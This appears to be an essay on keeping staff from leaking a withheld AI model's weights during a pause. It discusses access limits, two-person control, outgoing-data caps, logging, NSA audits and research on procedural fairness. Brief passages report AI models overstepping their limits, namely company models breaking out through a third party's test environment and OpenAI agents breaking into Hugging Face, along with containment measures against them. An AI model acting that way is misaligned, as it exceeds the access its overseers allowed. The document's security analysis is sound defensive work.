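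RAND would give no outside service access to the weights at level 3. But partners may have other routes to the model, and those also need listing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used Claude Mythos Preview and other models outside their assigned work. This may be the same incident as the private chat group's use of the model. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. In its first risk report, published in February 2026, Anthropic had not considered the platforms these contractors worked on as a source of risk.

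Partners that test a model often need it with its safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced three break-ins by the company's models to a misconfigured test environment inside a third party. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it would give its testing partners "recommended security controls" for riskier work. During a pause, a developer would do better to make such controls a condition of access, or to have partners test the model on the developer's own systems.

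### End standing access

Many staff keep standing access to weights long after the work that required it has ended. If a developer removes standing access, staff have to request access each time they need it, give a reason, and accept that the permission will expire. This does little to stop a would-be leaker whose work gives them a genuine reason to ask, but it shortens the time in which each person could act. Someone who decides to leak in a moment of anger will probably not have access at the time, and a request unrelated to their work would look odd.

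OpenAI reported on 18 August that it had reduced standing privileges in its research systems and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It made these changes mainly to contain its own models, but they also reduce the number of people who could leak weights.

At level 3, RAND would let nobody have persistent access, and would cap the number of people with each kind of temporary access:

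- 100 people could run their own code on the weights, on a server that limits what comes out.
- 50 people could work with the weights directly, on an isolated network.
- 20 people could make copies.

The experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts access aggressively, for example to the "low tens" of people. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The disagreement is partly about what counts as access. If access means being able to copy the weights, 20 people is already in the low tens, and many more can still use the model. RAND thinks that more restrictive forms of access to the weights can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity.

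A pause makes it easier to justify cutting access to the weights, because some projects have stopped and their staff no longer need it. The developer should remove all of a person's ways of reaching the weights at the same time, unlike the CIA, which removed only some of Schulte's access.

### Let people use the model without being able to copy it

Most staff who work with a model never need to read its weights. People who only want answers can send and receive text, as customers do. Researchers who train the model further can use functions that take in data and return results. Security staff have to check these functions, because repeated use might reveal the weights even if no function copies them outright.

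Researchers who need to run their own code can use a sealed server, which accepts as much data as they like but releases very little. For the most flexible work, RAND suggests an isolated room where the computers have no outside connections and guards make sure nobody brings in or removes an electronic device. Researchers can examine the weights freely there, because they can take out little more than they can remember or write down. Such rooms are expensive and do not suit large numbers of people.

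An insider restricted in these ways is in much the same position as a customer. They might misuse the model, or let a friend use it, but the developer can end that by closing the account.

Restricting access to the weights heavily burdens safety researchers. Some do interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. According to RAND, popular software for this work gives full access to the weights and so fails to meet level 3. Yet a developer needs safety researchers during a pause to find out whether the model is dangerous and how to make it safer. Shutting them out could make the pause longer and less useful.

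OpenAI moved safety and alignment work (alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend) to the more secure systems first. On 18 August, many other tasks involving GPT-6 Astra were still waiting. The company had reviewed its research tasks one by one to decide which could restart, and it admitted to "great cost and delays". Putting safety work first was sensible because that work can end a pause. But safety researchers are also insiders, and they need the same restrictions as anyone else.

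### Require two people for sensitive actions

Two-person control requires a colleague to approve or be present for any sensitive action. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. RAND also recommends that two people approve changes to sensitive code, because anyone who could rewrite the access system alone could bypass the approval requirement. At level 4, these changes are delayed by at least 24 hours so other staff have time to notice and block them.

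A leak could be much less likely if it required two people instead of one. If 30 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to leak in a given year, the chance that at least one is willing is about 3%. The chance that at least two are willing is about 0.04%, or about 70 times lower. Those two would still have to find each other, and either would take a serious risk by raising the subject.

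This assumes that the second person pays attention and decides independently. If colleagues approve one request in ten without looking, the risk cannot fall much below a tenth of 3%, or 0.3%. Members of the same team may also share a low opinion of the pause. The approver should therefore come from a different team and have enough time and technical knowledge to refuse.

Two-person control can also double personnel costs, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Protecting Against Leakers*. He wrote that the best defence is to need fewer trusted people.

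### The NSA after Snowden

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to do both after Edward Snowden, a contract system administrator, leaked documents about its surveillance programmes in 2013. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced that administrators would need another administrator present to reach or move key information. He warned that this would take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to change, according to Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*. Alexander also planned to replace 90% of the agency's roughly 1,000 system administrators with technology, HuffPost reported.

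In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of 40 planned security improvements. The Department of Defense Inspector General then examined seven of the 40 that dealt with privileged access, meaning more access than ordinary work requires. In August 2016 the auditors reported that the NSA had carried out two of the seven effectively and two partially, and had failed on the other three. Two-person control of data centres was one of the partial successes. The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. Government Executive (2017) nevertheless listed two-person control, without qualification, among the steps that the NSA had implemented.

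The attempt to reduce the number of people with privileged access went worse. The NSA did not know how many there were before the leak, and it later lost the spreadsheet it had used to try to count them. It took privileges away from some users and made them reapply, but the total then rose steadily. The agency's list of people allowed to transfer data on removable media had become corrupted before the leak, so in early 2014 the agency required all of them to reapply. It compared the number of requests with an old estimate that it could not support, called the difference a reduction, and declared the task complete. The number of people with this permission also rose over the next year.

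NSA officials replied that they had made extensive progress in a short time and that nobody can eliminate the risk from insiders. But in 2018 the agency's inspector general found that it had still not properly implemented two-person control at data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). Defense One (2019) reported the same problem a year later.

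The NSA had a huge security budget and a very public reason to act, yet in six years it failed to get two-person control working everywhere. Its experience is good evidence of how easily an organisation can announce a control and believe it is in place. It is weaker evidence of how well two-person control stops a determined insider, because the control was never fully in place. An AI developer has an easier task if it keeps its weights in a handful of places and not 15,000, but it may have little time, since OpenAI's pause on releasing Astra lasted only 27 days. A developer therefore needs to count its copies, and the people who can reach them, before any pause begins. Anyone checking its work should ask for the counts from before and after, and check in person that the racks are locked.

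### Limit outgoing data

Weights are so large that a slow enough connection can make copying them impractical. In 2025, Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the secure systems that hold its weights. These limits are useful against authorised people because they apply to everyone, and they still work if two insiders conspire or an approver has been careless.

Deciding how much data may leave is difficult. RAND gives the example of a limit of less than 1% of the weights' size per year. It also advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the files, because a quantised or partial copy could still be dangerous. A 1-terabyte model would then count as at most 100 gigabytes, so less than 1 gigabyte could leave per year.

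Some other examples in the same guidance are much looser. A limit of 400 kilobytes an hour allows 3.5 gigabytes out a year, and a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each of 50 researchers allows up to 600 gigabytes a year. A developer should set the total limit first and then divide it among the people who need access.

Experts also disagreed about this limit. Some called it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. It is easier to apply to a withheld model than to most models, since a withheld model has no public customers to serve. At level 4, RAND would enforce the limit in hardware on every connection, so an administrator could not raise it by changing a setting.

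### Log and review

Logs record who used the weights, when, and what they did. They cannot stop a leak by themselves, and reviewing them a week later is too late if the weights are already public. They mainly help by discouraging people who expect to be identified and by narrowing the search for the leaker afterwards. The CIA kept such poor records that it never established how much Schulte had taken.

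An insider with enough power over a system might also be able to alter its logs. At level 2, RAND therefore calls for logs that staff can add to but not edit, and at level 4 it calls for hardware to protect those logs. From level 3, security staff read a sample of the logs while software looks for unusual activity, such as a sudden rise in outgoing data. Security staff also review sensitive actions before they take effect, which is worth the delay because no other kind of review can prevent a leak.

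### Whether a developer's security standard covers insiders

A developer can have most of these controls without promising that they will stop its own staff. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, activated in May 2025, covers different people from RAND's level 3, despite the similar name. Anthropic designed it mainly against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. On 14 May 2025, it amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. Until then, the company had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

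An engineer who knows the systems that hold the weights could well count as a sophisticated insider, and is the kind of person those running a pause have to worry about. Two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing data would still make a leak harder, but Anthropic had not committed to making those controls strong enough to stop such an engineer.

The company has since revised its policy several times and now publishes risk reports with a section on the security of its weights. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that hacking ability accounted for more of the changes in that report, including those to the appendix on weight security, than anything else. Yet hacking is not one of the four threats that the policy formally covers, so the company had no formal threshold for that danger to use in deciding how well to guard Mythos Preview.

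OpenAI's disclosures are more recent but less specific about staff access. On 7 August it announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", along with restricted network access and more monitoring. Encryption protects weights from someone who steals a disk, but it does little against an insider whose access lets them use the decrypted weights. Neither that post nor the one on 18 August gives the number of staff who can access the weights or mentions two-person approval, and an outsider would need to know about both to judge the pause.

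### Knowledge that staff carry in their heads

A developer can take away someone's access to the weights but not their knowledge of how to build the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work on weights to this knowledge, drawing on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. It uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such insights are valuable because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

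Weights can be kept in one place, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation, and the most valuable are not necessarily harder to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. They warn that the risk grows with the number of employees and contractors who work with an insight.

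A leak of weights is a more urgent danger than a leak of training methods, because a method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. An employee who posted a training method online would help a few well-equipped competitors, but not the criminals who could use a finished model. Over several years, though, the method may be worth more to those competitors than the weights, because they can apply it to every model they build.

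Access limits are therefore better at preventing a public leak than at stopping a rival from catching up. Compartmentalisation can help stop a rival only if it starts early, because staff who have built the model will remember how they did it. It can also conflict with the need to show staff why the developer has paused. A developer can reduce that conflict by sharing the results of its danger tests widely while keeping the training methods within the teams that use them.

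### When a cut in access is worth the resentment

Taking away people's access may anger them and make them more likely to leak. The formula can be used to calculate how much the risk per person would have to rise for the cut to backfire. With a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 per person, cutting the list from 1,000 people to 30 lowers the chance of a leak within a year from 63% to 3%. If resentment then triples the risk from each of the 30, the chance rises to 8.6%, which is still far below 63%.

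To cancel the gain completely, each person's risk would have to rise to a value q at which 30 people are as dangerous as 1,000 were before:

(1 − q)^30 = (1 − 0.001)^1,000

This gives q = 0.033, about 33 times the original risk. As long as each person's risk is small, the break-even multiple is roughly the old number of people divided by the new one. Smaller cuts can therefore be cancelled out by much less resentment. Cutting access from 100 people to 30 no longer lowers the overall risk if resentment multiplies each person's risk by about 3.3, and for a cut from 50 to 30 the multiple is about 1.7.

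But the calculation overstates the benefit of the large cut, because it assumes that only the 30 people on the new list can still reach the weights. Administrators of the storage, the network and the access system may be able to reach them without appearing on any list of researchers. Snowden and Schulte both had administrators' powers. Some of the 970 people removed may also have kept an old copy or still have a way in that nobody closed. The table adds 40 administrators and then one in ten of the removed staff, using numbers invented for illustration.

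| Who can still reach the weights | People | Yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 each | Yearly risk if resentment triples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 on the new list | 30 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| The 30 and 40 administrators | 70 | 6.8% | 19% |
| The 30, the administrators and 97 removed staff | 167 | 15% | 39% |

The cut still lowers the total risk in every row, but in the last row most of the expected gain disappears. Removed staff also have the most reason for resentment, so their individual risk may rise more than anyone else's. The developer can bring the total back down by finding their copies of the weights, closing their routes to them, and putting administrators under two-person control. Once only a few dozen people actually have access, these measures will usually reduce the risk more than another round of removals.

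## Making the pause one that staff accept

Even if a developer limits access tightly, a few dozen researchers and administrators will still be able to reach the weights. They are less likely to leak them if they accept the pause. People can accept a decision they think is wrong, and the psychologist Tom Tyler studied why.

### Why people obey rules they dislike

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police, the courts and their own behaviour, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People were more likely to obey the law if they thought the authorities were legitimate, meaning entitled to obedience.

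Tyler later applied the idea to companies. *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (Tyler, 2005) compares two ways to get staff to follow rules. A company can watch people and reward or punish them, or it can rely on their own sense of obligation. That sense depends on employees believing that the people who make the rules are entitled to make them, and that the rules fit their own moral values. An employee who thinks a pause is harmful no longer believes the rules fit their values, at least for this decision, so the developer depends on the employee believing that it is entitled to make the decision.

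Tyler argues that the first belief comes mainly from fair procedure, and much less from whether people get the result they want. Staff judge whether the company makes decisions neutrally, uses facts, applies rules consistently and lets people contribute. They also judge whether it treats them politely and respects their rights. They look for both kinds of fairness in the company's formal rules and in their own supervisor's behaviour, and they tend to rate the supervisor as fairer. A team leader who understands the reasons for a pause may therefore explain it better than a message to all staff.

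### Two surveys of employees

Tyler and Steven Blader tested the theory on employees and described the results in an article for NYU Stern, New York University's business school. In the first study, 540 staff at a division of a multinational bank, who had worked there for 13 years on average, filled in confidential questionnaires. Blader and Tyler measured how often people followed rules, how often they did so when nobody would know (which they call deference), and how often they broke rules. They then compared two sets of possible causes. One was belief in the company's legitimacy and values. The other was the expectation that a supervisor would notice a breach, together with how much being caught would hurt.

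The beliefs predicted behaviour better than monitoring and punishment did. But people may flatter themselves in a questionnaire, so the second study also asked supervisors to rate their staff. It covered 4,430 employees from many companies and 831 supervisors, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*. In the employees' own answers, the beliefs again predicted deference and rule-breaking better. Monitoring and punishment were better predictors of ordinary compliance, a result Blader and Tyler had not expected.

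The result for deference matters most here, because someone who leaks weights probably expects to get away with it. But the evidence is only suggestive. In the surveys, people who thought their company legitimate also reported following its rules, which does not prove that making a company fairer would change anyone's behaviour. One statement used to measure legitimacy was "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified", and people who agree with that are almost bound to say they follow rules. The questions also concerned everyday policies, not whether to commit a serious crime for the good of humanity.

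Tyler estimates that incentives explain about 10% of the variation in employees' behaviour. This figure describes differences among ordinary employees under ordinary supervision. It does not measure the share of leaks that controls prevent, because a locked server stops employees regardless of how they differ in other ways.

Most tests of the theory have been in policing, and that research gives similar reasons for caution. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), value fair treatment in its own right but make only modest predictions about its effect on obedience. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy* points out that far fewer researchers have tested the theory on companies and their employees. The Institute for Public Relations nevertheless advises managers to reduce or eliminate surveillance, because it may undermine people's own motives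 for following rules. That advice could be sensible for expense claims, but it would be reckless for model weights, because one disloyal person among hundreds of loyal staff is enough to leak them.

### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

OpenAI's staff have already overturned one decision by the company's board. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in protest (Fortune, 2023). By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman soon returned as chief executive.

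The board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. In their letter, the staff first attacked "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" (Neowin, *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). The directors had given them little to judge the decision by. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified in 2026 that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). A pattern is harder to explain in a short announcement than a single event, and the staff had no agreed standard to compare it with.

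Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another director, had written a long memo accusing Altman of lying. In sworn testimony, published as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to several people named in the memo, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He also said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

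The comparison has limits because the board was dismissing Altman, not pausing development. Altman was popular, many employees held shares that would lose value if the company fell apart, and Microsoft had made it easy to leave, so even a perfectly fair process might have failed. The 97% figure also overstates how many people were sure the board was wrong. Sutskever himself signed a letter supporting Altman's return, and later said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

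Still, the directors made mistakes that someone running a pause could repeat. They prepared in secret, consulted few of the people involved, and misjudged how the rest would react. The staff responded openly and together, and nobody is publicly known to have leaked weights during the revolt. People have less reason to act secretly on their own if they believe they can win the argument in public.

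### Who decides, and who gets a hearing

Legal authority alone would not make staff accept a pause announced by a chief executive, just as it was not enough for OpenAI's board. Staff will want to know who examined the evidence and what those people stood to gain. A developer can name the reviewers, include someone whose technical judgement the researchers respect, and exclude anyone whose bonus or rival project depends on the decision. An outside evaluator would also help reassure employees who suspect a commercial motive.

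Tyler uses "voice" to mean a chance to put one's case to decision-makers who take it seriously, which doesn't require a vote. Before a pause becomes final, the developer could show the test results to everyone with access to the weights, ask for written objections and answer the strongest ones in writing. If the danger is urgent, it can pause first and hear objections over the following week.

Staff will soon see a hearing as a formality if it never changes anything. The people running it should be able to name a change that an objection led to, such as an exemption for a harmless project or an extra test. When they reject an objection, the reason they give matters more than their tone. Better explanations of the CIA's four refusals might not have stopped Joshua Schulte, but they would have taken the agency almost no effort.

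### What is known of staff opinion

Nobody has published a good survey of how AI companies' staff feel about pauses. The nearest thing is Pacing the Frontier, a statement that employees of the leading companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask for a pause now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

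On the evening of publication, Andrew Trask divided the number of signers by each company's headcount on LinkedIn. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*:

| Company | Share who had signed | Signers | Headcount on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

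The signature count does not show that 90% of Anthropic's staff oppose slowing down. It was taken on the day the statement appeared, and about 90 more people had signed by the time thezvi wrote about it. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. The LinkedIn headcounts depend on people keeping their profiles up to date, and they include sales staff and recruiters, some of whom may never have seen the statement. The Google figure is the weakest of the three, because some signers work in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, which the headcount may not include.

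People may also decline to sign a statement they agree with because they avoid public statements, distrust the US government, or think the wording too weak. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, shows that nearly a quarter of the signers (267 of 1,134) had signed anonymously. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. If so many people hid their names when agreeing with their employer, those who disagree with a pause are unlikely to come forward unprompted.

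Signing a statement also doesn't mean that someone would support a particular pause. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed or surveyed 37 signers of a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month halt to training the largest models. They reported in Communications of the ACM that many of the signers had neither expected nor advocated a pause. These people had signed to put pressure on regulators, to warn the public, or to give developers an excuse to be careful. One anonymous signer of the 2026 statement, from Meta, wrote that people had exaggerated the advanced hacking abilities of frontier models. That person supported the option to slow down, but might well have thought that OpenAI was wrong to hold back GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability.

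A developer that wants to know what its own staff think has to survey them anonymously about the actual pause. The survey should ask separately whether they agree with the decision and whether they would abide by it anyway, because staff who disagree but would comply are not a problem. Pacing the Frontier cannot separate these two questions.

### The conditions that signers attach

About half of the seventy signers who left public comments mention coordination between companies or countries. The table also lists some of the other conditions, all from comments in akrolsmir's copy except the last, which thezvi quotes.

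| What the signer wants | Signer | How they put it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals must slow down too | Dylan Moore, OpenAI | A slowdown has to be enforceable and international, and the US should keep its lead |
| Measured risk | Dawn Song, Meta | Arbitrary thresholds could stifle innovation without capturing the real danger |
| Public decisions | Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Democratic processes, not individual companies, should set the pace |
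| Rules for private models | Brandon Houghton, OpenAI | Otherwise the strongest abilities may end up with "a select few" |
| No concentration of power | Luke Drago, Thinking Machines | Many proposals for a pause would put AI in too few hands |
| An end | vie McCoy, OpenAI | Will "fight to ensure we don't pause forever" |

A pause by one developer fails several of these conditions, because it doesn't bind rivals and the company decides on it alone. If staff keep using the withheld model, as Anthropic's did with Claude Mythos Preview, the pause also creates the situation Houghton warns about. Employees who signed the statement in good faith could therefore object to their own employer's pause without contradicting themselves.

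The condition about rivals is the hardest to meet, and it matters to anyone who believes that competitors will soon build the same thing. Many signers doubt that one company would achieve much by stopping alone, and Nolan reports experts' view that companies want a neutral body to verify that everyone has slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, dismissed the whole effort, writing of the signers' employers, "It is their company. They could just stop" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). He is right that they could, but his remark doesn't address the signers' doubt about stopping alone.

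A developer acting alone can still give staff part of what they want. It can campaign for a rule that applies to all developers, publish what it knows about rivals' progress in the capability that prompted the pause, and say which developments elsewhere would make it reconsider. It should not promise to resume as soon as anyone else catches up, because then the least careful competitor would decide when the pause ends.

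Some staff would object more to having no pause than to having one. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its pause. If the people most worried about a model leave, those who still have access to it will be more optimistic on average, and colleagues will be less likely to talk an optimist out of leaking the weights.

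### Criteria set beforehand, and Anthropic's dropped commitment

A published threshold lets staff argue about the standard before anyone knows whose project it will stop. When a model later reaches the threshold, the developer can show that it set the rule in advance. Tyler says people look for this consistency, but it only works if they believe the developer will keep the rule when following it would hurt the developer.

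Anthropic has given them a reason to doubt that. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the unilateral commitment, arguing that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones carry on, the world may end up less safe.

That argument is respectable, and many signers of Pacing the Frontier would agree with it. A promise that nobody expects a company to keep is worth little, and withdrawing it openly is more honest than breaking it in a crisis. But the competition was foreseeable in 2023. Both the staff who took the commitment seriously and those who dislike pauses have learned that the company will change a rule when the drawbacks of following it look too great, which makes the next threshold less persuasive.

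Anthropic still holds things back. It withheld Mythos Preview in April and delayed its next training run in November. It made the first decision outside its formal policy and explained the second by its own judgement of what it needed to improve. Employees who trust the leadership may accept such decisions readily. For those who do not, there is no longer a firm rule to appeal to, and a dissenter can more easily see the pause as one executive's opinion against their own. Nobody has published a measurement of trust from before and after the change, so the size of the loss is unknown.

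OpenAI was also changing its rules. On 18 August, with Astra still on hold, the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, Axios reported. Most of the document dated from 2023, when the dangers it described were still theoretical. The rewrite may have been overdue, but when a developer changes a standard while a model is on hold, opponents of the pause may suspect that managers are trying to justify it, and supporters may suspect that they are trying to end it. A developer can avoid most of this suspicion by judging the current model under the old version and applying the new one only to later models. If the old version is dangerously wrong, the developer can depart from it and explain why.

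### What scientific moratoria show

Scientists have sometimes voluntarily paused promising work and kept to the pause. The recombinant DNA moratorium began in July 1974 with a letter from the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues. It asked researchers everywhere to put off a narrow set of experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding genes from animal viruses, and left much other research alone. The signers worked in the field themselves, and Berg had already put off one of his own experiments. They also called for the conference that later met at Asilomar, so everyone knew how the halt would end.

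The best-known breach came later, under safety guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976 and its grant holders had to follow. Early in 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco was racing a group at Harvard to copy the rat gene for insulin. The team used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. The researchers said they had misunderstood the difference. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, but the public did not hear about the breach until the journal *Science* reported it that September.

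The UCSF team was in a hurry, and the rule was easy to misread. There is no sign that they objected to the guidelines on principle. During an AI pause, a researcher who misunderstands which copies or projects it covers might likewise move weights somewhere unsafe without intending a protest. Even a fair pause would need plain rules and quick answers to questions to prevent some of these mistakes.

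In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that might make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They included the heads of the two laboratories whose work with ferrets had caused the alarm. They still said the research was valuable, but stopped to give governments and the public time to discuss it. This is close to what a developer wants from staff who disagree with a pause. But the halt lasted about a year, and when it ended in January 2013, only researchers in countries that had settled their safety rules could resume.

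The flu researchers chose to extend their halt, but employees who had planned for 60 days and then waited a year might feel cheated. A developer that cannot predict how long safeguards will take should announce the tests that would end the pause and the dates on which it will review them, without promising a release date. The tests also give opponents of the pause something useful to do, since helping the model pass them safely is the quickest way to end it.

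These moratoria had advantages that an AI pause lacks. The scientists imposed the halts on themselves, while most AI staff would have a pause imposed on them. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and many depended on the same public funders. A biologist who broke the halt would have gained little without publishing, which would have exposed the breach, but someone who leaks weights can achieve their aim anonymously. A single leak also defeats the purpose of withholding a model, while a single forbidden experiment might have done no harm.

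### The one determined dissenter

The moratoria suggest that a profession can accept a pause, but a developer also has to worry about the single employee who does not. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research finding that fair procedure has much less influence on people with strong moral conviction, the feeling that an issue is a matter of fundamental right and wrong.

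In one experiment, a group had to decide how to divide a donation to a charity that took a side on abortion. Participants who had a say thought the procedure fairer than those who did not. But participants with strong moral convictions about abortion judged the decision only by whether the charity was on their side. Similarly, when the US Supreme Court ruled on assisted suicide, the strength of people's convictions on the issue was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the court.

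In another experiment, participants read about a legal decision, filled in a questionnaire and were supposed to return the pen. They were more likely to steal it if the decision had offended their moral convictions. Stealing a pen is very different from leaking a model, but the result is discouraging. Skitka and colleagues also report that strong convictions make people feel obliged to act and more able to resist pressure from a majority. An employee who believes that a pause is letting patients die may consider a fair hearing irrelevant.

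This limits how much acceptance can reduce the total risk. In the earlier example, 99 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a year and one has a 1 in 20 chance. If a fairer process halves the risk from the 99 but doesn't change the risk from the other person, the chance of a leak falls only from 5.9% to 5.5%.

Fairness may help more before anyone's disagreement becomes a moral conviction. The same review finds that emotions predict the growth of moral conviction more reliably than beliefs about harms and benefits do. Managers who mock the optimists or call them reckless could turn a technical disagreement into a moral one. No one has tested whether respectful treatment prevents this in a workplace, but treating people respectfully takes little effort.

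The larger benefit probably comes from the effect on the dissenter's colleagues. Where two people must approve any copying of the weights, a determined dissenter needs someone else to cooperate or look away. As an invented example, suppose a dissenter has a 1 in 20 chance of trying to leak the weights, and one colleague in ten is resentful enough to approve a suspicious request. The chance of a leak would be 0.5%. If a fairer process cut the share of such colleagues to one in fifty, that chance would fall to 0.1%, even if the dissenter had not changed their mind. A dissenter who can choose the approver will pick a sympathetic one, so the developer should make that choice.

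## Managing pay, work and monitoring during the pause

Even a pause that staff consider fair can cost them money, interrupt their work and put them under closer monitoring. The best-known evidence on how employees react to a loss imposed by their employer, and on how much a good explanation helps, comes from three American factories that made small mechanical parts.

### The factories that cut pay

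*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) studied a company that had lost two large contracts. To avoid layoffs, the company cut everyone's pay at two of its plants by 15% for ten weeks. The third plant did not depend on those contracts, so its pay stayed the same and it served as a comparison.

Greenberg chose at random which of the two plants would get a full explanation. At that plant, the company president held a 90-minute meeting, showed charts of the company's cash flow, and said the cut applied to everyone, including the president. The president spent about an hour of the meeting answering questions and apologized repeatedly. At the other plant, a vice president spoke for about 15 minutes, blamed the lost contracts, and offered to answer one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane.

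Every week, headquarters staff who did not know what Greenberg expected to find measured how much stock had gone missing without a known cause. Losses at the three plants were similar before and after the pay cut but differed during it.

| Plant | Stock missing during the cut | Resignations during the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Pay cut, brief explanation | 8.9% | 12 of 52 |
| Pay cut, full explanation | 5.7% | 1 of 63 |
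| No pay cut | 3.7% | 0 of 65 |

Compared with the plant where pay stayed the same, losses were 5.2 percentage points higher after the brief explanation and 2.0 points higher after the full one. If the full explanation caused this difference, it prevented about 60% of the extra theft. Staff who heard it also rated their pay about as fair as before, despite earning 15% less.

The main weakness is that Greenberg had only one plant for each treatment. His statistical tests compare ten weekly figures from each plant. They show that the gap lasted, but they cannot rule out that it came from some other difference between the plants, such as how much workers already trusted their managers. The two meetings also differed in length, information, remorse and the speaker's rank, so nobody can tell which of these mattered. The figures also do not show whether a few people stole a lot or many stole a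 little.

Later research supports parts of the result. In a laboratory experiment described in 1Cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, students who heard only a curt explanation of their pay took extra money more often than students who heard a long one. *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey at 18 fast-food restaurants, found that how fair staff thought procedures were helped predict how much theft they saw. Their opinions of their pay and of how managers treated them personally did not, which fits the factory study less well.

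The missing tools in Greenberg's study, like the stolen pens in the research on moral conviction, are better evidence about widespread resentment than about the rare person who would commit a serious crime. But a leaker needs a sympathetic colleague, and resentment could still produce one.

### What to tell staff about the money

A developer can copy much of the better meeting. Someone senior should explain in person what the pause will do to bonuses, vesting and planned share sales, and stay until people run out of questions. Executives should bear the same losses as everyone else, and should claim to only if it is true. Greenberg warns that an explanation works only if people see it as honest and not manipulative.

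New work was on its way, so the president could promise at the meeting that the pay cut would last ten weeks, and the company kept the promise. This part of the meeting is harder to copy because a developer usually cannot promise an end date. It can still give a date for the next update on pay and guarantee particular payments until then, whatever happens to the model.

The explanation could also cover who a leak would hurt. In a later study, Greenberg asked 270 customer service staff to take $2 in pennies as payment for completing a survey. CU Times' *Turning to Ethics to Prevent Employee Theft* (2002) reports that they were less likely to take too much if they had heard the money was their manager's. People may likewise think harder about a leak that would hurt colleagues and strangers than about one that would infringe the company's property rights.

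### Does monitoring prevent rule-breaking or provoke it?

A pause usually brings more monitoring, and some research suggests that this can backfire. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of more than 100 American employees, in which those who were monitored were more likely to ignore instructions, take unapproved breaks and steal office equipment. Employers may monitor more where staff already misbehave, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 200 employees tasks and a chance to cheat, and the half who were told that they were under electronic surveillance cheated more.

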